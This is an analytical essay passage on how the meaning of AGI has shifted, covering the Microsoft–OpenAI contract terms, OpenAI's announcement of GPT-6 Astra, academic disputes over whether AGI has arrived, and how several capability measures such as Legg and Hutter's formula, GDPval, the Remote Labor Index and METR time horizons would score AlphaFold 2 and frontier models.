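OpenAI (2025) announced the next version on 28 October 2025 in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. An independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI. Verification would end the companies' revenue-sharing agreement, as well as Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods if these had not already expired in 2030. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any made after AGI, and could now pursue AGI on its own.

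Microsoft had reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, and the panel reduced this risk. In return, Microsoft supported OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI stood to lose up to $10 billion if it didn't complete the conversion by the end of the year.

The panel looks like the best of the arrangements, because a company could no longer be the only judge of its own claim. But OpenAI did not announce who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members, or what definition they would apply. Willison quotes a joint statement of 27 February 2026 in which the companies said the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

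Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft made both largely irrelevant. OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that it would share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," up to a total cap. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both read this phrase as the end of the AGI clause. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. On a hypothetical $50 billion in annual revenue, it would owe Microsoft $10 billion. A verified declaration of AGI would have ended these payments under the October terms, but it would not reduce them under the April terms.

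Microsoft gained more predictable income from OpenAI and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, the change that Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share in a fresh step* (2026) emphasised. OpenAI gained the cap and permission to sell all its products through other cloud providers. It had good reason to want that permission, since Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in it.

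| Date | What counted as AGI | Who would decide | What a declaration would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Nobody named | No contract yet |
| 2019 contract | Almost the same wording | OpenAI | Microsoft would lose commercial rights |
| 2023 contract, as reported | The same, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI | Microsoft would lose rights, though reportedly not to technology developed by 2030 |
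| October 2025 contract | Not announced | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Revenue sharing would end |
| April 2026 contract | Not announced | Not announced | OpenAI's payments would continue |

### Whether gain is evidence of motive

Somebody gained from each change to the meaning of AGI, but the gains alone are weak evidence that the companies made the changes for money. Two companies rarely sign a contract unless both expect to benefit, so we should expect to find gains whether they were manipulating the definition or just bargaining over an awkward clause.

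Companies also had an innocent reason to revise the definition. As Willison points out, companies whose agreements depend on AGI need something more concrete than the charter's wording. An accountant can check a profit figure, even if that measure has faults.

The published record doesn't support the claim that OpenAI lowered its standard for AGI to get out of its contract with Microsoft. The order of events is more informative than the gains. If escape had been the aim, OpenAI should have declared AGI while doing so could still release it from its obligations. Instead, it agreed to a harder test, then to outside verification, and finally to payments that didn't depend on AGI at all. Its president welcomed the AGI era only after that. Perhaps OpenAI would have preferred an easier test and Microsoft refused.

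Aguilera Briones offers a fairer way to judge a definition written by an interested party. A definition's author is less independent if they profit from a particular verdict, as a company would be if it wrote the safety standard for its own products. This doesn't make the definition false, but we can hold it against the definition without knowing what anyone intended.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "goal lottery" for cases where incentives, circumstances or luck lead people to adopt a goal that its merits don't justify. They give OpenAI's economic definition of AGI as an example, because it reduces complex social and scientific questions to economic measures. Investors may be more willing to fund a company that promises AI that can do most of the world's paid work than one that promises AI that learns efficiently, so the economic definition could spread even if everyone who used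 it was sincere.

Microsoft's $92 billion target doesn't show that anyone changed the definition of AGI to make money, because investors normally want a return. Showing that would require more direct evidence, such as a message proposing a new definition because of what it would earn.

### What OpenAI said when it released Astra

Altman had been playing down the term for a year before Astra's release. According to a Fortune report that enlightenedspectator cites, he called AGI "not a super-useful term" on CNBC in the summer of 2025. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* quotes him as telling the Sources podcast, a few days before the release, that AGI was at best "a very poorly defined term" and that he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term. On 3 September 2026, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

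The two men's positions are logically compatible, since someone can think a term is poorly defined and still believe a machine fits it. But if the chief executive is right about the term, we learn little about the machine from the president's announcement. Aguilera Briones notes a similar tension between Altman's doubts about the term and OpenAI's continued fundraising on the promise of building AGI.

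Brockman was asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. According to The New Stack, which Siegler quotes, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept." Under the October 2025 terms, the expert panel would have had to verify a formal declaration. The April amendment removed OpenAI's clearest financial reason to make one, though the company could still benefit from the publicity. It also removed the only outside check the companies had announced.

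Brockman is one of the few people whose earlier standard for AGI we have in writing, because he and Sutskever published a definition in 2019. At the Astra briefing, according to Forlini, he said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had originally predicted. He was openly admitting that his forecast had been wrong, but it is unclear from this remark whether he still accepted the 2019 definition, under which Astra would have to outperform people at most economically valuable work to count as AGI.

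In his published remarks, he mostly offered other kinds of evidence. He mentioned century-old mathematical problems that models had solved and said people could use the models to speed up the economy. He also gave special importance to Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person would. This is closer to the charter, because a system that can use ordinary software can attempt a great deal of office work, though that doesn't show that it outperforms the people who do it.

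OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of work, and the hacking test on which Astra got a perfect score covers very little of it. OpenAI had a more relevant test, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that one of the company's own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch. This was presumably GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025 to test models on tasks from 44 occupations. A high score would not have settled whether Astra is AGI, since someone can do well at separate tasks and still be unable to hold a job for months. OpenAI may have had a harmless reason for the omission, so we can't infer that Astra did badly.

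Brockman may believe that Astra meets the 2019 definition, but he didn't show that it does or say what was wrong with the definition. It is therefore more accurate to say he set the old standard aside than that he lowered it.

The Australian Computer Society reported the following week that AI experts questioned his claim. Goertzel told Musser that he had been using Astra and that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. He thought it lacked a creative spark. This objection is reasonable if AGI has to be creative, but weak under OpenAI's charter. An employer would probably say that a worker as good as Goertzel and much faster outperformed him. We would still need to know whether the same was true of most other people's work.

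### The argument that AGI had already arrived

Some people dated the arrival of AGI earlier than Brockman did. In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, known for a standard textbook on AI, said that AGI was already here. Their evidence, as Musser summarises it, was that the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas now calls language an "AGI-complete" task, one that brings much broader abilities with it. Today's models can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

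This argument depends on the model's breadth and requires no particular level of skill, so someone can accept it without being impressed by any of the model's work. Its weakness is that many people who use the term AGI also expect human-level ability.

Chen and colleagues made a newer version of the case in *Nature* in February 2026. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a short reply there and a longer one online. The longer reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, says that Chen and colleagues rely on benchmark performance and treat success on the Turing test as evidence of AGI. It objects that benchmarks isolate narrow skills and that developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on similar material.

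Their example of a gamed Turing test is Eugene Goostman, an older chatbot that exploited superficial conversational cues and gullible judges. Jones and Bergen would have been a better source for this objection, because they concluded that the test measures humanlikeness even though GPT-4.5 had passed it.

In some medical studies, models answered accurately even when key inputs were missing, but became unstable when the questions changed slightly. The first result suggests shortcut learning, since a model that can answer without the relevant information may not be using that information when it has it.

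The critics' economic evidence is less persuasive. They cite 2023 analyses that found AI could reliably perform only a small fraction of the tasks in typical occupations, and a 2025 estimate that AI-driven automation would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The 2023 analyses do not show what a 2026 model can do. The productivity estimate depends partly on how quickly firms adopt AI, and even a very capable system would add nothing to productivity if nobody used it. The critics also object to defining AGI in economic terms, which makes their reliance on such figures slightly awkward.

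The critics' deepest objection is that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people and could do so with new ones, but we don't conclude that pigeons can reason abstractly. The critics compare this with a study in which language models and people judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people, but they stayed confident when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, while people became more cautious.

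The news study found a real weakness, at least in the models it tested, and researchers can check whether newer models share it. The study found this weakness by looking more closely at what the models did, which is a reason to keep using behaviour as evidence and to test it when the answer is uncertain as well as when it is clear.

### What the older definitions demanded

The main disagreement is partly about what AGI originally meant. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that people can claim AGI has been achieved only because they have redefined it. They describe the original idea as robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. If this is right, those who say AGI has arrived have lowered the standard, but if the older definitions required only breadth, the critics have raised it.

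Goertzel's 2014 definition already included the demand for unfamiliar problems. High scores on tests that resemble the training data would not have satisfied him, so the critics did not invent this requirement to reject Chen and colleagues' claim. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answer it better because they cite tasks for which nobody had directly trained the models. It remains unclear how different those tasks were from anything in the training data.

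A requirement for reliability is harder to find in the older definitions. The critics cite one by Legg and Hutter from 2007, which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. An agent that often fails will achieve fewer goals, so reliability affects how intelligent it is. But this definition makes intelligence a matter of degree, and Legg and Hutter give no threshold at which an agent becomes AGI. The critics also cite a 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues that requires reliability more explicitly. It may be a good definition, but it isn't evidence of what people meant by AGI twenty years ago.

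Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't support the complaint about internal processes either, because it depends only on what an agent achieves. An agent that reached its goals by statistical approximation would get the same credit as one that reasoned like a person. Quattrociocchi and colleagues may be right that intelligence involves more than this. If so, they should say that Legg and Hutter's definition was inadequate, rather than cite it as the standard that others abandoned.

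Economic definitions of AGI date back to at least 1997, so any critics who think they are a recent corruption are also mistaken. Gubrud's definition that year required a system to be able to take over essentially any industrial or military operation. That is stricter than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work," and nobody has shown that a current system meets it. Still, it suggests that people who judge AGI by the work it can do have not abandoned the original meaning.

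Toner quotes another early definition, from Pennachin and Goertzel, that shows how selective both sides can be. It describes a program that can solve "a variety of problems in a variety of different domains," which current language models can plausibly do. The definition also requires the program to control itself autonomously and have its own thoughts, worries and feelings, but hardly anyone now considers whether a model has worries when deciding if it is AGI.

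The critics have a good historical case against treating benchmark scores as sufficient evidence of AGI, but a much weaker one against judging AGI by behaviour. Those who say AGI has arrived can fairly claim that language models are general in a sense the field's pioneers would recognise, but not that the pioneers required nothing else. Musser similarly writes that AI reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions, but still lacks essential faculties by others.

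Some people have also raised the standard for AGI. Agüera y Arcas says that many now use "AGI" for what he would call artificial superintelligence, or bring in questions about consciousness and souls. The pioneers also expected machines to surpass people, but Goertzel regards the human level as an arbitrary point along the way. Requiring superhuman ability before calling a system AGI therefore sets a higher standard than Goertzel did.

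### Whether a declaration matters

Some computer scientists reply that it doesn't matter when AGI arrives because AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose builders could see at once that it worked and whose use had immediate effects. AGI has no such threshold. Businesses would need years or decades to develop products, train workers and reorganise themselves around even a very capable system. On this view, a company's announcement that it has reached AGI gives nobody a reason to act, and we can tell only in retrospect whether a system changed the world as people expected AGI to.

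Brockman partly agrees, though his conclusion is more triumphant. He suggested that people would look back in a couple of years and date AGI to about this time, so he too leaves the judgment to hindsight.

However, a declaration of AGI can matter when people have attached consequences to it, even if the machine itself has not changed. Before April 2026, a declaration could have affected rights and payments worth billions of dollars under an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. Governments could also attach consequences by writing AGI into a law or a treaty. Aguilera Briones points out that whoever sets the definition can change valuations and trigger or delay regulation.

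Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a research goal for another reason, which is that a shared word can make researchers believe they have a shared goal. A laboratory trying to automate paid work and one trying to build a machine that learns from few examples may need different methods, and society may want only one of them to succeed. The paper therefore recommends several specific goals in place of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues still see value in contested terms such as privacy and fairness, because disagreement about them can reveal conflicting values that people should discuss.

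Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single central idea. In her view, the term was still useful in the early 2000s, when AI systems recognised postcodes or filtered spam, because it pointed toward systems that could do many different things. It didn't matter much whether someone meant most tasks or all of them, because no machine was close to either.

The best AI systems are now advanced enough that the differences between definitions of AGI matter. Their abilities are uneven, so they can satisfy one definition years before another. Toner thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways.

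This is a good reply to the claim that the term was always meaningless. Language models are much closer than chess programs or AlphaFold to what Goertzel's circle wanted, so the term did describe a real direction for research. But that doesn't make it a test of whether AGI has been achieved, and Toner doesn't claim that it does.

She suggests that people name the particular change they expect, such as AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. For a more distant goal she would accept "superintelligence," which is also vague and may eventually have the same problem as "AGI," but is still far enough away to give a direction.

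The specific milestones should last longer if someone explains how to check them. For example, "fully automates AI research" doesn't specify whether a person may still choose the questions or approve the experiments. OpenAI's charter definition could have been a useful milestone if the company had explained how to measure economically valuable work and asked someone independent to measure it.

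## Measures of general capability, applied to AlphaFold and to current models

OpenAI's charter doesn't explain how to measure AGI, but several groups have tried to score or grade general capability. One approach tests a machine on every problem that a computer program could describe. Others compare it with people one ability at a time, give it paid work, or track how quickly its scores are rising. AlphaFold 2 does badly on nearly all of these measures, though not always for the same reason.

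### Every environment at once

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turn the phrase "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
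- μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards and receives its actions.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
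- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Learning therefore raises an agent's score under the formula, because the agent doesn't know at the start which environment it is in.

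There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves the weight for each extra bit of complexity. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 12 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/4,096. A specialist that earned the full reward in the most complex one and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.0002. An agent that earned half the reward in each of the two simpler ones would score about 0.078, or 320 times as much.

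Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that IQ tests rely on it too. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The objection is serious because the weights alone explain why the specialist loses in the invented example.

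Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue as an example of a specialist. They rank it below a crude learner that records which actions have been rewarded after each observation, picks the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. They also wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. This possibility makes the formula an awkward guide to human-level AI, though it may be acceptable in a definition of intelligence in general.

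Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program that describes each environment. We can find a short program but can't always prove that it is the shortest, because some shorter programs run for a very long time without finishing, and no general method can tell us whether they ever will. A practical test could include only a finite sample of environments, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to build such a test and conceded that this "is not straightforward."

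Complexity also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small. But even 10 extra bits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Two testers who chose different languages could therefore rank the same two agents differently.

To apply the formula to AlphaFold 2, we can imagine an environment that presents protein sequences and rewards accurate structures. AlphaFold 2 would earn nearly the full reward. But a program describing this environment would have to contain either the true structures or enough physics to work them out, so the program would be long and the environment's weight would be tiny. The reward would therefore add very little to AlphaFold 2's sum, much as with Deep Blue.

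### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at DeepMind, 2023) proposes grading a system separately for performance and for generality. At Level 1, a system performs as well as or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Levels 2, 3 and 4 require it to reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, which for English prose means adults who write English fluently. At Level 5, it outperforms everyone.

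On the other scale, a system is either narrow or general. A general system can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, but need not have robotic abilities. It is rated at a given level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues rate systems by what they can do in tests, whether or not they have been deployed, because laws or safety concerns may keep a capable system out of use.

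According to *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, the scheme places AlphaFold at Level 5, but only for a single task. This rating is less impressive than it sounds because few people can predict a protein's shape without software. A program may outperform them all and still be of little use to a biologist. CASP's comparison with other programs and with laboratory measurements better shows how good AlphaFold is.

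In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer a finer scale of generality, with a level for systems that can operate across most human cognitive domains. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that they objected to treating generality as all or nothing. AlphaFold 3, for example, is much broader than AlphaFold 2, but the original scheme counts both as narrow.

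The larger problem is that the levels have no test. Morris and colleagues call their placement of systems approximate and write that unambiguous placement will need a standard set of tasks. They don't settle which tasks make up "most" of cognition. The version revised in September 2025 still lists Level 2 general AI as "not yet achieved." A model like GPT-6 Astra clearly belongs in the general column, but people could disagree about its level.

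### Ten faculties

In March 2026, a DeepMind team that again included Legg proposed a way to do the testing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

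Testers first give the system private, independently checked tasks for each faculty. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentages, with no overall score.

The paper contains profiles only for imaginary systems, because many of the tests don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also warn that many good tests are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, to build the missing tests.

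This standard is lower than the one in the levels of AGI because it compares a system with adults in general, not just those who have the skill. A system that translated Japanese badly could still beat most of a representative sample of Americans. The standard is also far lower than the one Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, had set two months earlier, when he asked for the abilities of Einstein and Picasso. The framework has no separate faculty for creativity, partly because people disagree about how to measure it.

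Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools, though they admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. For example, a general model with AlphaFold built in would beat everyone in the human sample at predicting protein structures. But if the people could also use AlphaFold, as the requirement for equal conditions suggests, the advantage would disappear because they would get the same structures.

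### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the term for acting as "a constantly moving goalpost" and proposes a fixed definition of AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Gary Marcus, one of the paper's many authors, rejected the claim in 2026 that AGI had arrived.

"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of data on how scores on different mental tests correlate. The paper adapts such tests for machines and gives each of ten domains a weight of 10%. A system that passes every test scores 100%, which the paper equates with AGI.

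| Domain, worth up to 10 points | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The domain scores are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing memories, meaning it couldn't retain what it learned from one day to the next. In memory retrieval, it scored four out of six for fluency and zero out of four for avoiding false statements. In August 2026 the project site of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so the best-known score of this kind is for a model more than a year old.

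The tests consist of instructions and examples for a human examiner rather than a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for developers to train on them, but two examiners might give different marks. The theory is a good fixed reference point because nobody could revise it to favour a particular AI company. However, Aguilera Briones points out that people still have to decide how to adapt the tests, treat memory, and weight and combine the domains.

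GPT-5's score depends on how the domains are weighted. It would be 44% if storing memories counted for 30% of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, and 63% if storing memories counted for nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, and they accept that other schemes could be reasonable.

AlphaFold 2 would score about 0%. It can't read a question or remember a conversation, and none of the domains includes predicting a protein's shape.

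### How an average can hide a zero

A system with full marks in nine of the ten domains would score 90% overall even if it could not store memories. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example, compare the condition to amnesia, and recommend reporting all ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also objects that a system scoring 90% on speed earns nine points even if it remembers nothing between sessions.

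Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that strength in one ability shouldn't make up for the absence of another. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s1^p + s2^p + … + s10^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s1 to s10 are the ten domain scores, and p controls how far a high score can compensate for a low one. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which a single very low score pulls down even further. Fourati's combined score is the average of M(p) over p from −1 to 1. He used slightly different figures for GPT-5, which add up to 58%.

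| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Combined score | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 looks more than halfway to AGI in the first row and far from it in the third, although both rows use the same test results. Fourati's method is a useful warning, but his exact percentages don't mean much. The geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a score of 16%, but a number a hundred times smaller would give about 10%.

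The geometric mean can also exaggerate progress. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 30% and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54%. A company could report either result, even though the model's memory would still be poor. These calculations use the figures in the earlier table.

### Paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the company's charter definition than an intelligence test is. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and, within each, the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks from their own work, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a presentation. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

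The main results come from 220 of these tasks. Experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which, though they could sometimes guess from the style. Graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 paper, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. That result is far too old to describe a model from late 2026, and OpenAI apparently left GDPval out of its launch of Astra.

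GDPval covers work that a person can do alone at a computer from complete instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded manual work and tasks that depend on talking to coworkers or on unwritten knowledge. When they gave models less context, performance fell. Telling GPT-5 to check its work carefully raised its win rate by five percentage points.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on larger jobs from the freelance market. Its launch paper, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025), presents it as a way to find out whether progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning leads to automation. The index contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish. Human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept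 the result, using a professional's work as the standard (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% at launch. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has since reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the rise to the nine months between October 2025 and July 2026. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models better supporting software, which may account for some of the gain.

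In October 2025, the best model on GDPval was close to parity with professionals, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index failed on 39 projects out of 40. Both benchmarks counted a tie as a success, but the Remote Labor Index used freelance projects that averaged at least 25 hours, more than three times as long as a GDPval task, and many involved three-dimensional design or video. People could therefore cite a careful study to claim either that AI could do half of professional work or that it could do hardly any.

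AlphaFold 2 can't attempt the tasks in either benchmark, although its work is valuable. Measuring one protein structure by experiment can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, whereas the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects were worth $144,000 in total. These benchmarks count how many kinds of job a system can do, so a system that does one very valuable job gets no credit for it. Hendrycks and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that the iPhone also generates billions of dollars without being intelligent.

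### Trends

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Its researchers estimate how long each task, mostly in software, takes a skilled person. They give the same tasks to a model and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

In this formula, t is the time a person needs, b determines how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the model should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks but only 20% of four-hour ones. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that people can safely leave the model to work for an hour.

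METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes, but a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* could report only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because METR considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. The measure was most useful while models failed many of the long tasks. It now needs longer tasks, which are expensive because skilled people have to do them too.

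METR's time-horizon method gives an absurd result for AlphaFold 2. A laboratory may need years to measure a structure that AlphaFold predicts quickly, so on that task alone AlphaFold's horizon would be several years. Yet it would fail every one-minute task in METR's collection. The time horizon makes sense only for a system that can attempt the whole range of tasks and tends to fail more often on longer ones.

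Epoch's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. Its statistical model estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each AI model by finding the values that best fit the known scores. Epoch can then compare two AI models that have no benchmarks in common, provided that results from other models link their benchmarks. It can also add harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate. In September 2026 the index put GPT-6 Astra at 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

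The units are arbitrary, so 167 isn't a percentage of anything and no point on the scale marks AGI. Like the average of ten domains, a single number also hides how much a model's ability varies from one area to another. If a model nearly passes the hardest tests available, the index can't measure its capability very precisely. AlphaFold 2 has no score on the index because it can't take the tests.

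### AlphaFold 2 and a frontier model compared

Most of these groups never tested AlphaFold 2, so its results in the table are inferred from what the system can do. Where Astra has no published result, the table shows either another recent model's result or that there is none.

| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Frontier model | Does AlphaFold 2 count as progress toward generality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's formula | Very low | Probably much higher, but nobody can calculate it | By a negligible amount |
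| Levels of AGI | Level 5, narrow | General, level disputed | No, only in performance |
| Ten faculties | Can't take most of the tests | No published profile | No |
| Ten domains | About 0% | None for Astra; 57% for GPT-5 | No |
| GDPval | Can't attempt the tasks | None given at Astra's launch | No |
| Remote Labor Index | Can't attempt the projects | 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 | No |
| Time horizon | No meaningful value | At least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview | No |
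| Capabilities Index | No value | 167 for Astra | No |

AlphaFold 2 would not have counted as a substantial step toward general capability in 2020 under any of the measures. This judgement doesn't extend to the research behind the system, because a model's scores don't show where its techniques came from.

### Where the measures agree and conflict

All these measures require some breadth, which is why AlphaFold 2 does so badly. They differ more in what they require a system to do with an unfamiliar task. Legg and Hutter's agent has to discover how each environment works, and Burnell and colleagues want private tasks whose solutions the system hasn't seen. GDPval's tasks resemble work that professionals do every day, so a model could do very well on it by learning ordinary office work thoroughly. That would be weaker evidence that it could cope with something new. The ARC-AGI tests concentrate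 on how quickly a system acquires a new skill, which is a separate question.

These measures treat reliability differently. METR's main figure requires success only half the time, and the Remote Labor Index reports how many projects succeed but not whether a client could have predicted which ones. Hendrycks and colleagues allot four points to avoiding false statements. AlphaFold 2 has an advantage here because its confidence score marks doubtful predictions. A language model that marked its own doubtful answers equally well would be much easier to use.

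Learning after training matters a great deal in some of the measures and hardly at all in others. It raises an agent's score in Legg and Hutter's formula, and the levels of AGI require a general system to learn new skills. GDPval gives a model one task at a time and doesn't measure whether it improves with experience, which an employer would care about in a new member of staff. Reynolds similarly objects to testing a system only once, because a single session can't show whether the system will remember anything later.

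The two approaches also conflict over workarounds. A model with no lasting memory can keep a long record of earlier work and reread it each time. Under Burnell and colleagues' approach, this could count as memory if the record was part of the system and the method worked. Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutes "capability contortions" and say they can make a model look more general than it is. Their best argument is the practical one that rereading takes a lot of computation and, they expect, will fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. If a model did such work well with its notes, still giving it zero for memory would be hard to justify, since people rely on diaries too.

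### Whether the scores predict anything else

A measure of general capability should predict how well a system will do on tasks that weren't in the test, but there is little evidence that such measures do. Scores on many AI benchmarks rise and fall together, so a model's position on the Capabilities Index should help predict its score on another benchmark. That is useful, but we can't infer from it how the model will do outside benchmarks, because the benchmarks may share the same faults.

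Fourati compares his scores with results on other tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's 24% than to 58%. But there is no reason a percentage on one scale should match a percentage on the other. Leading models later approached the human level on ARC-AGI-2, and nobody has shown that their combined scores on the ten domains rose to match.

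In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which both test paid work, to go along with real usefulness. They don't think high scores would mean that AI could take over whole digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Their expectations are sensible, but they aren't a measured relationship between a model's score and what happens when a firm gives it a job. The gap between 47.6% and 2.5% in the same month is a reason for caution even when using scores on one set of paid tasks to predict scores on another.

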